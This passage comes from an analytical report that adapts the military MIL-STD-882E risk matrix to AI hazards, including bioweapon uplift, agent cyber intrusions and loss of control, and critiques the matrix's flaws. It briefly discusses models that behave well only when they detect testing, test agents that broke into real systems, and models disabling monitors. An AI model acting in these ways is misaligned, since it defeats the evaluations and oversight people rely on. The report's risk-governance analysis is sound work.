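| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
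| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

These ratios affect what a rating means, though nobody meant them as prices on a life. The experts in the 2026 survey gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organizations and governments added no new AI safeguards. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, and one of them was inequality and unemployment. That looks less alarming given that a $100 billion loss is enough to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on money because it is easier to quantify.

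A high threshold suits a law that imposes duties only for the gravest dangers. It would be a poor substitute for the military table, because a developer that started its top category at 50 deaths would downgrade every hazard that could kill only one person. It also doesn't separate extinction from smaller disasters, since California's definition has no further level above 50 casualties and OpenAI's has none above severe harm.

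### Whether extinction differs in kind

Arguments for giving extinction its own severity category usually start with the loss of future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps hundreds of millions of years, and killing everyone would prevent all those lives.

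Some people reject the idea that unborn people count in this way. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy and is indifferent to creating more happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the eight billion people alive, and the absence of their descendants wrongs nobody. Extinction then sits at the top of an ordinary severity scale. An official could multiply a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by eight billion and compare the result, 8,000 expected deaths, with the other risks in the log. If future generations count, the expected loss has no clear upper limit, and even a minute chance of extinction could outweigh every other hazard. Some people take this as a reason for extreme caution, while others think it shows that something is wrong with the calculation.

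A second argument for a separate category is that humanity cannot recover from extinction. Societies rebuilt after the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and after the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. But it is hard for an analyst to decide in advance which disasters are recoverable. A pandemic that killed 90% of humanity might or might not lead to extinction through famine and war. If the category includes anything that could conceivably end in extinction, it has to include the bioweapon hazard and many others.

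The argument from learning is the most relevant to a safety standard, and it does not depend on the moral status of unborn people. System safety relies on correcting mistakes. When the generator's hoses burst in the desert, the program office revised its estimate and sought a new acceptance. The Pentagon's rules developed in the same way. *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (Forbes, 2014), an Air Force briefing, reports that in 2007 officials began requiring risks to be accepted before people were exposed to them, because people had died in aircraft tests and in vehicles prone to rolling over. After human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the estimate, so it has to be right the first time, which a procedure that relies on learning from experience cannot guarantee.

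This argument applies equally to a permanent loss of human control, in which the survivors might fully understand the mistake but be unable to correct it. It therefore supports a severity category for outcomes that leave people unable to recover and change course, with extinction as the clearest example. A developer could place this category above several bands based on death toll. Analysts would still disagree about borderline cases, as they do when rating the severity of familiar hazards such as fuel fires.

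### Who may change the categories

The military standard allows such changes, which it calls tailoring. A program must use the published definitions and matrix unless officials formally approve alternatives under the policy of their military department or agency. Any alternative must also derive from the original tables, and subdividing the Catastrophic category could plausibly meet that requirement.

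The Air Force has been stricter. In 2014, program offices could add numbers to the verbal probability levels but could not change the severity definitions. Forbes explains in the briefing that High and Serious had to mean the same thing in every program. He adds that it would not be credible to ask the service's top acquisition official to accept a High risk that could not cause death, a loss above $10 million or irreversible environmental damage.

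The rule has since become slightly more flexible. Under the Department of the Air Force's (2025) life-cycle management instruction, a program can still add numbers that agree with the verbal probability levels without permission. Only the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase, can approve a departure from the severity categories.

An AI developer would need a similar restriction, because the team that wants to release a model has an interest in how the company defines Catastrophic. Raising the threshold from one death to 50 would lower the ratings of existing hazards without making any product safer. Adding a category above Catastrophic would not lower any ratings, so a company could reasonably make that change easier to approve.

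## Assigning a probability level to a hazard that has never occurred

After analysts rate a mishap's severity, they rate its probability. MIL-STD-882 defines six probability levels in words, and an optional appendix adds example numbers.

| Level | In the life of one item | Across a fleet | Example number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 10% or more |
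| B, Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 1% to just under 10% |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 0.1% to just under 1% |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | One in a million to just under 0.1% |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that it may never happen | Unlikely, but possible | Below one in a million |
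| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

The example probabilities in the appendix are lower than the verbal definitions suggest. The appendix pairs "likely to occur sometime" with a probability of 0.1% to just under 1%, though most people would take the phrase to mean better than even odds. A Probable mishap "will occur several times" in the life of an item, yet its example probability is below 10%.

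The choice of exposure explains part of the gap. Analysts can count mishaps per flight hour, per missile fired, per year of service or over an item's whole life, and the appendix does not specify which of these its numbers use. A fault with a 5% chance of causing a mishap each year would cause about two over 40 years of service, which roughly fits the wording for Probable. The numbers also match the fleet descriptions if the fleet has about 1,000 items. If each of 1,000 generators has a 0.5% chance of catching fire during its life, the Army should expect five fires, which fits the word "several".

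The standard requires a program to document any numerical definitions it uses. Without that record, two people can use the same word for very different risks. In Khlaaf's sample assessment of a language model, Occasional runs from 0.1% to 10%, which includes the standard's entire Probable band.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a chatbot gives fatally wrong medical advice once in every billion conversations. Measured per conversation, the mishap is well within the Improbable level. But if the service handles a billion conversations a day, the mishap causes a death a day and is Frequent for the service as a whole. Both ratings are correct but use different denominators, which is why the standard calls for programs to define the size of the fleet.

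For a generator program, the natural item is one generator. A model has no obvious item. An analyst could pick a conversation, a customer, or one version of the model over its whole time on the market. Copies of a model also share their faults. One generator's hose can burst while the others hold, but a trick that gets one user past a model's safeguards will probably work for everyone until the developer blocks it.

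The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026 could receive almost any probability level, depending on the denominator. Anthropic's first search found three cases in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, which is Remote. Dividing the four known incidents by the roughly 481 million transcripts the company scanned gives about one in 120 million, which is Improbable. Per year of testing, the incidents are Frequent. The most informative denominator would be the number of runs with an open internet connection, because a properly isolated model cannot break into anything outside.

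A developer should therefore measure exposure over whatever the official is asked to approve. If an executive is deciding on a six-month public release, the relevant probability is the chance of at least one mishap among all users in those six months.

### What a clean test record can show

With a denominator settled, the most direct source of a number is testing. Suppose a model completes *n* tests without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each test is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

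(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. It takes 3,000 clean tests to get below 0.1%, and about three million to get below one in a million, the usual requirement for the Improbable level. If one of *n* tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so getting below one in a million takes about 4.7 million tests.

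AI is easier to test than most weapons because a developer can run a model three million times, whereas no weapons program could fire that many missiles. Hegna (2019), in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, proposed testing all safety-critical software through repeated runs. Testers would draw a random sample of the software's possible runs and, if none produced an error, calculate an upper bound on the mishap rate. Hegna, a retired safety engineer who called his memoir "non-scholarly advocacy", faulted revision E for measuring software and hardware risks in ways that nobody can compare.

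The bound holds only if the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. AI tests usually break both conditions.

The trials are not independent because software faults are systematic. Khlaaf contrasts them with hardware failures, which happen at random and at measurable rates. If two processes in a program wrongly use the same variable, that design flaw remains until someone changes the design. Repeating similar tests therefore adds little information. Three million prompts that are slight variations on 1,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. The bound would then be about 0.3%, which supports a rating of Occasional.

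Tests are also unrepresentative, since users make requests that no tester imagined and attackers search for requests that make the model fail. Once somebody publishes a flaw that random prompts would trigger once in ten million tries, others can trigger it nearly every time. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, hoped to derive failure probabilities from mathematical bounds on a model's error rate, but warned that the data would have to match the model's intended use. They knew of no practical way to determine failure probabilities for new software of any kind. The available statistical method relied on past use of exactly the same software, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to start again after each update.

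A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a worse problem, because more trials do not help. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it could pass three million tests and still cause harm in use. A model can also behave better in use than in tests, as with the research model that stopped its attack in 2026 once it recognized a real company. In either case, the failure rate in tests is a poor estimate of the rate in use.

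Developers can reduce this problem by disguising tests or sampling real conversations. These methods work best for the outside-intrusion hazard, since a tester can build a realistic fake network and watch what an agent does. But nobody can give a model a real chance to escape human control and record the result as a trial.

### Outside intrusion: incident data and causal models

When direct testing is not enough, analysts can break a mishap into steps and estimate the probability of each. For the outside-intrusion hazard, suppose staff leave the internet connection open in one run in 100, the agent attacks a real system in one of every 50 such runs, and one attack in five succeeds. Multiplying these invented figures gives one intrusion in 25,000 runs, which is Remote. An automatic check that misses only one in 1,000 open connections would reduce the rate to one in 25 million, which is Improbable.

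A model like this lets a developer use different evidence for each step, such as network records for the open connections and simulations for the agent's behavior. It also shows which mitigation would help most. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, a team careless enough to leave a connection open may also be slow to notice an attack.

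The most detailed published models of AI-related hacking cover people who use AI to attack others, rather than AI agents that break into systems on their own. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of them, for scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model calculates expected annual losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

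The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and each had to supply 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. Because this was too laborious to repeat for every scenario, the researchers had a language model play five different experts to produce the other estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of total losses.

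The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The average of the human estimates was above the 75th percentile of outcomes, so a minority of very bad outcomes dominated it. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, perhaps because they overlooked that baseline.

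Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline data are also weak, even though hacking is common. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A developer modeling its own agents would have better data if it searched its records.

### Bioweapons: modeling an attack without precedent

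Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of breach reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have not occurred.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) nevertheless gives a numerical estimate for one version of the hazard, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model has six parameters: the number of people with each educational background, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti drew on past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

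The model compares a baseline with a hypothetical AI system that lets a further 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. It assumes no new safeguards. The brackets hold 90% intervals:

| Estimate | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
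| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the higher figure.

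Measured per year, each of Righetti's two intervals covers three of the standard's levels. The baseline could be Remote, Occasional or Probable, and the estimate with AI could be Occasional, Probable or Frequent. A Catastrophic hazard is a High risk at Occasional or above. A developer that accepted the whole interval with AI would therefore know that the most senior official has to decide, even though the interval's lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of almost 90.

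These numbers don't determine how much of the probability to assign to the developer. In this calculation, AI adds about 0.85 percentage points to the baseline. That increase would be Occasional by itself, but the total is just high enough to be Probable. If several companies sell similar models, each could argue that the attacker would have used a competitor's. It makes sense to record both the total and the increase from the company's own model in the hazard log.

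### How well experts estimate biological risk

Most of Righetti's parameters depend on judgment, and a laboratory trial has tested some of the judgments behind such estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had language models on three basic tasks involved in producing a virus. Five of the 76 with only the internet completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI.

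Seventy-seven forecasters predicted the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

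The trial was too small to show how much AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The forecasters' predicted ratio, slightly above two, lies inside that interval. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports another experiment, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it.

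Experts have also erred in the other direction. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's estimate as a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025. A log entry that relied on their timing would have been out of date from the start.

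Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters in the laboratory study for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including outbreaks from laboratory accidents. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's estimates, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2%. The trial gave them new evidence about laboratory skills, but not about how many people want to start an epidemic. Some of the new agreement may therefore have come from forecasters adjusting their estimates towards the group's.

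### Loss of control: forecasts without a model

For loss of control, the available numbers are mostly forecasts of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. These estimates include catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, so they do not isolate loss of control.

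The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed national security professionals and asked about loss of control more directly. A third of respondents expected AI to operate irretrievably beyond human control within ten years. On a separate question, 40% gave at least a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people or more.

Estimates of extinction vary even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. In a large survey published in 2024, AI researchers gave a median of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% to extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100, though people who attend such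 a meeting are likely to be more worried than most. AI Impacts also acknowledges, in the *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, that seemingly unimportant changes to a question's wording alter the answers.

Taken at face value, these opinions range from Improbable to Frequent. A single forecast can also fall into different levels depending on the time period used as the denominator. A 10% chance by 2100 is Frequent over the whole period but works out at about 0.14% a year, which is Occasional.

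Analysts commonly treat each estimate as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this Bayesian approach, with results from model evaluations as one source of evidence. For rare disasters, though, the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After ten years without a disaster, the analyst should still give the higher figure a probability of about 48%. Analysts therefore have to learn almost entirely from evidence about earlier steps toward a disaster, such as whether models try to disable their monitors.

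### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of quantification can cite the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events, including failures of individual parts. The engineers could do this without a history of meltdowns because they had records for many of the parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of such methods on a complex engineered system.

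Numbers also make it easier to catch mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the nine hacking models, gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply damage tenfold. If real losses do not change, reviewers know the forecast needs correcting, whereas a forecast that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numbers can also help people find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who disagree about bioterrorism may discover that they agree on how many people could make a virus and disagree only on how many would want to.

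A more cautious group, which for now includes Murray and colleagues, would let numbers inform a decision without settling it. Righetti expects high-stakes AI decisions to involve "irreducible uncertainty" and cites research that recommends combining numbers with qualitative analysis for terrorism. One practical reason for caution is that ranges tend to get dropped as a report moves up an organization. An executive who sees "0.15% a year" on a slide may never learn that the upper end of the interval was 1.4%.

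Others doubt that a novel AI hazard has a meaningful probability level at all. Khlaaf's objection to assessing general models without a stated use also applies to probability. Jackson and colleagues, who want better risk models, concede that the classical methods fit AI poorly because they assume engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. If analysts miss a route to disaster, they will underestimate the risk by an unknown amount. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion, defenders of the method behind the hacking models agreed with a critic that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case.

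Skeptics have an alternative in STPA, the search for unsafe control actions described earlier. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to find weaknesses in how people and institutions oversee an AI system. This can lead to better safeguards without any probability estimates, but the MIL-STD-882 matrix still requires a probability level, and even Khlaaf rates her sample hazard Occasional.

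The skeptics' objection is much stronger against low ratings than against high ones. A few incidents are enough to establish that a mishap is not Improbable, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify rating a novel hazard Improbable. Three million clean trials are not feasible for loss of control, and a causal model leaves out any route to the mishap that its builders missed. A developer who rates such a hazard Improbable is almost certainly guessing, while a rating of Occasional or higher may have some support from incidents, experiments or forecasts.

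### Falling back on words

MIL-STD-882E prefers numerical data when they are available and representative. When they are not, it calls reliance on the verbal probability levels "necessary and appropriate".

A qualitative probability level works well enough for a generator. An engineer who has never seen a particular fuel hose has seen hundreds like it, and "Remote" can summarize that experience. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system escaping human control. Using a word such as "Remote" for that hazard obscures ignorance that a number would have exposed, and the word is harder to challenge.

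For a hazard without precedent, an analyst could defend either of the two lowest probability levels above Eliminated. A Remote mishap is "unlikely, but possible", while an Improbable one is so unlikely that it may never happen. These descriptions are nearly synonymous, but the choice between them can determine whether a senior official sees the risk. If the hazard is Catastrophic, a Remote rating sends the decision to a program executive officer, while an Improbable rating leaves it with the program manager.

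OpenAI's analysts used this fallback when they rated the misuse of Codex for weapons as Improbable. The rating was reasonable for a weak model, but their tests provided far too little evidence to support a probability below one in a million.

One advantage of a verbal level such as "Remote" is that it doesn't imply a precise measurement, as an invented probability of 0.03% does. A developer can keep that advantage by recording the verbal level together with a numerical range, the denominator and the source of the estimate. Readers of the log could then distinguish a rating based on 141,006 test runs from one based on nine people's opinions.

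The standard has no level for "unknown", so the developer also needs a rule for choosing within a wide range. A cautious rule would assign the highest level that the evidence cannot reasonably exclude. Both risks would then be High. The bioweapon hazard, with an AI system like the one Righetti describes, would be Frequent on an annual basis, because the interval reaches 13%. Loss of control would probably be Occasional or higher, because the median expert's forecast is 1% by 2030 if progress is rapid.

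The drawback of this rule is that anyone could force a High rating by imagining a disaster that nobody can disprove, and top officials would soon be signing acceptances for far-fetched risks. The developer would therefore have to require a plausible mechanism before applying the rule, which would bring judgment back in at an earlier stage. The rule would still be better than falling back on verbal descriptions of probability, because staff who wanted a lower rating would have to produce evidence for it. For software, the standard handles missing probabilities differently, by requiring more analysis and testing of the functions that could do the most harm.

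## Combining severity and probability in the risk matrix

Once analysts have rated a mishap's severity and probability, they look up the pair in the risk matrix. The standard of the Department of Defense gives each pair a code, such as 1A for Catastrophic and Frequent, and assigns it a risk level:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
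|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

Under the standard, a Catastrophic, Improbable hazard is a Medium risk, so a program manager can accept it without the user representative's concurrence. Some websites incorrectly show it as Serious.

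Three of the four severity categories are rated Medium when the probability is Improbable. An Improbable injury that makes someone miss a day's work therefore has the same risk level as an Improbable event that kills everyone. The U.S. Air Force numbers the 20 cells from most to least urgent, but this hardly helps, because a Catastrophic, Improbable hazard comes twelfth, just behind a Marginal, Occasional one.

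### How extinction can go to a junior official

Suppose an AI developer adopts the standard unchanged, including the example probabilities in its appendix. Its log contains two hazards for the same six-month release:

| | Human extinction | Death of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9 in 10 million | 2 in 1,000 |
| Probability level | Improbable | Occasional |
| Severity category | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
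| Risk level | Medium | High |
| Who accepts it | Program manager | Component acquisition executive |
| User concurrence | Not required | Required |
| Expected deaths | 7,200 | 0.002 |

Expected deaths are the probability of a hazard multiplied by the number of people it would kill, which is eight billion for the extinction hazard and one for the other. The extinction hazard has 3.6 million times as many expected deaths, yet the more junior official decides whether to accept its risk.

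This happens because the matrix caps severity at Catastrophic. Both hazards are in that row, so only probability can separate them. In a weapons program, a mishap with a probability of 9 in 10 million would have to kill more than 2,200 people to have more expected deaths than the other hazard.

The standard does not require multiplying severity by probability, but skipping that step does not justify the matrix's rating of extinction. People who reject expected deaths as the measure of risk often do so because they consider one huge disaster worse than many small ones, and they would want extinction rated even higher than expected deaths imply. A defender of the matrix would have to argue for ignoring probabilities below one in a million, however many people were at risk.

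Adding a severity category above Catastrophic would fix the problem only if the new category was rated High even at the Improbable level. The matrix rates a single death High at a probability of 0.1% or more, which is 0.001 expected deaths. The same threshold would make the extinction of eight billion people a High risk at a probability of about one in eight trillion. No evidence could show that a hazard's probability was lower than that, so in practice the whole category would have to be rated High. Dividing Improbable into finer levels would not help by itself.

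Another possible fix is to include the Air Force's figure for projected losses, which would show the 7,200 deaths to whoever signs. For a Medium risk, however, the Air Force requires only a record of the hazard and the reasons for its rating. A developer would have to require the loss figure for every Catastrophic hazard, and the program manager would still sign.

A developer could also use expected deaths instead of the matrix to decide which official must accept a risk. That would rank the risks correctly, but it would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well, and a rater who wrote "one in a hundred trillion" could still keep an extinction risk from reaching senior officials. The safest fix is to send any hazard that could plausibly cause extinction to the most senior official, whatever its probability.

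### Cox's results

The extinction example is an extreme case of a general weakness of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) concluded from a mathematical analysis that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

One reason is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. Two hazards that could each kill one person may both have a probability level of Remote, and therefore a risk level of Serious, even if one is almost 1,000 times as likely as the other.

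Matrices can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late that explains the proof, shows why. On a graph of severity against probability, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward curve, because a larger loss must be less likely to carry the same risk. Matrix cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve cuts through them, and some risks in a higher-rated cell are smaller than some in a lower-rated one.

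Cox proposed a minimum test for risk matrices: every risk in the top level should be larger than every risk in the bottom level. A matrix can pass only if no top-level cell shares an edge with a bottom-level cell. MIL-STD-882E passes for financial losses when analysts use the appendix's probabilities. The smallest High risk is then an expected loss of $10,000 (for example, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million), while every Low risk is an expected loss of less than $1,000.

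The middle levels are less reliable. A 90% chance of losing $90,000 is only a Medium risk, though its expected loss of $81,000 is eight times that of the smallest High risk. In a log of only these two types of hazard, the matrix would misorder every pair containing one of each, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right. This is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of hazards in which the more severe mishaps are less likely. AI hazards may well follow that pattern, since chatbots make small errors every day and no AI system has caused a global disaster.

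Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through one of Cox's examples using revision C of the standard. One vehicle leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably deserve the highest frequency rating. The first is a Medium risk because its severity is Negligible, and the second is a High risk because its severity is Marginal or Critical, even though the first loses more than five times as much fuel.

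The matrix can understate the risk from small, very frequent errors, partly because it has no probability level above Frequent. Suppose an AI billing agent makes a million errors a day, each overcharging a customer by $5. Each error is Negligible and the risk is Medium, but customers lose $5 million a day. The standard's definition of a mishap includes a series of events, so the developer can log a month of overcharging as one mishap, which would be Catastrophic.

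Other matrices have further flaws. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, summarizes a review which found that most published matrices had inconsistent coloring. Some cells marked red, for unacceptable, held smaller risks than cells marked yellow.

### Disagreement among raters

Cox also warned that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because severity and probability both require judgment. Later research on hazards in public leisure activities found vast differences between assessors' ratings. These differences remained even after long reflection, partly because the assessors had different beliefs and worldviews.

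Disagreement is especially likely when one hazard has several possible outcomes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the example of a fire, which might hurt nobody or kill several people, and notes that it can be difficult to choose which combination of likelihood and consequence to use. The outside-intrusion hazard has the same problem. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a real system once in 25,000 test runs. The damage is usually below $100,000, but one intrusion in 1,000 costs more than $10 million. Three analysts could rate this hazard differently:

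- The usual outcome is Negligible and Remote, so the risk is Low.
- The worst outcome is Catastrophic, with a probability of one in 25 million, so the risk is Medium.
- An analyst who combines the worst severity with the probability of any intrusion gets Serious, which is a mistake.

The Air Force's assessments use whichever mishap produces the highest risk, which here gives a rating of Medium. A developer needs a written rule like this before it starts rating risks.

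People can also misread a finished matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, people answered questions about flood risks using one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text. Across the two experiments, the matrices did not always work better than text. People understood them better when the axis labels rose as steeply as the risks, with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 in place of 1 to 5. The military matrix labels its probability levels A to E, so the code 1D does not show an executive that level D (Remote) covers a thousandfold range.

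### The defense that a matrix only routes decisions

Defenders of the matrix often argue that critics expect too much of it. They see it as a way to direct each decision to a suitable official, who then reads the full assessment, rather than as a measure of risk. The Air Force uses the matrix this way, as Forbes describes.

In *Back to Basics*, Wilkinson and David (2009) consider matrices suitable for ranking risks against one another but not for judging whether a single risk is tolerable. MIL-STD-882E is consistent with that limit because an official makes the judgment. OpenAI's index for Codex exceeded it by declaring some combinations of severity and probability unacceptable. However, the reversals Cox describes also cast doubt on using matrices for ranking.

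The routing defense largely answers the objection based on Cox's figure of less than 10%, because a component acquisition executive with two High risks to consider can read both files and judge which is worse without the matrix. But the extinction example is a routing failure, because the Medium rating keeps the file from reaching the executive. The UK Ministry of Defence advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. It accepts that a matrix can pick out such issues for closer study, but the matrix in the extinction example fails to do so.

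### Many acceptable risks can add up

Officials accept risk one hazard at a time, but people are exposed to all the hazards at once. Clemens (2000), a system safety engineer, pointed out that the risks of separate hazards add up, so a system can be dangerous even if each hazard in its log looks acceptable. Suppose a developer lists 20 independent routes to loss of control and gives each a probability of 0.09%. Every route is Remote and therefore Serious. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.8%, which is Probable and therefore High. The program executive officer could accept all 20 without the component acquisition executive ever seeing the total.

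Dividing hazards more finely can also conceal a bad rating. A Catastrophic hazard with a probability of 0.15% is High, but if an analyst splits it into two equally likely hazards, each has a probability of 0.075% and is only Serious. Clemens called this an opportunity for "artful deceit", and noted that it can pass for extra thoroughness. His example is a vehicle that might lose a front wheel at highway speed, causing a fatal crash. An analyst who examines the failure of one wheel stud finds that the other studs take the load, so the analysis no longer includes the fatal crash.

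The Army's rule that each hazard must have one source, one mechanism and one outcome makes it easy to justify splitting a risk into separate entries. A developer could keep the detailed entries but add a parent entry for any loss of control, rate it on the combined probability, and send it to whoever has the authority to accept the total risk. None of the standard's eight elements requires the developer to do this.

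Adding up risks takes more information than filling in a matrix. Analysts need numerical probabilities, because they can't add categories such as Remote and Occasional, and every estimate must cover the same period and group of users. They also need to express every risk in common units. The standard has no such units for hardware and software, as Hegna complained. If two entries describe the same mishap, analysts must count it only once. When hazards share a cause, such as a model's tendency to deceive its monitors, adding their probabilities gives only an upper limit on the chance of at least one mishap.

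Even a careful estimate of total risk includes only the hazards that someone has listed. As Clemens observed, a thorough analyst can make a system look riskier than a careless analyst would. A fixed limit on total risk would therefore reward developers for searching less thoroughly for hazards, unless someone independent checked the search.

### Pressure at the boundaries

For a Catastrophic hazard, the decision to accept the risk moves down one rank when the estimated probability falls below 0.1%, and another when it falls below one in a million. At that second threshold, the user representative also loses the power to block acceptance. A tiny change in an estimate can therefore make approval much easier to get. The Air Force's list of offices and commanders that must review an airworthiness risk has four entries for a Serious risk and eight for a High one. Engineers who work for the program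 manager choose a probability level knowing how it affects approval.

Car manufacturers face a similar temptation. Their safety standard combines scores for severity, exposure and controllability to determine how demanding the development process must be. According to Krisper, lowering one borderline score can move a product from the strictest level to the second strictest and halve the development effort. The definitions are open to argument because one exposure level means "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next means "once a month or more" for an average driver.

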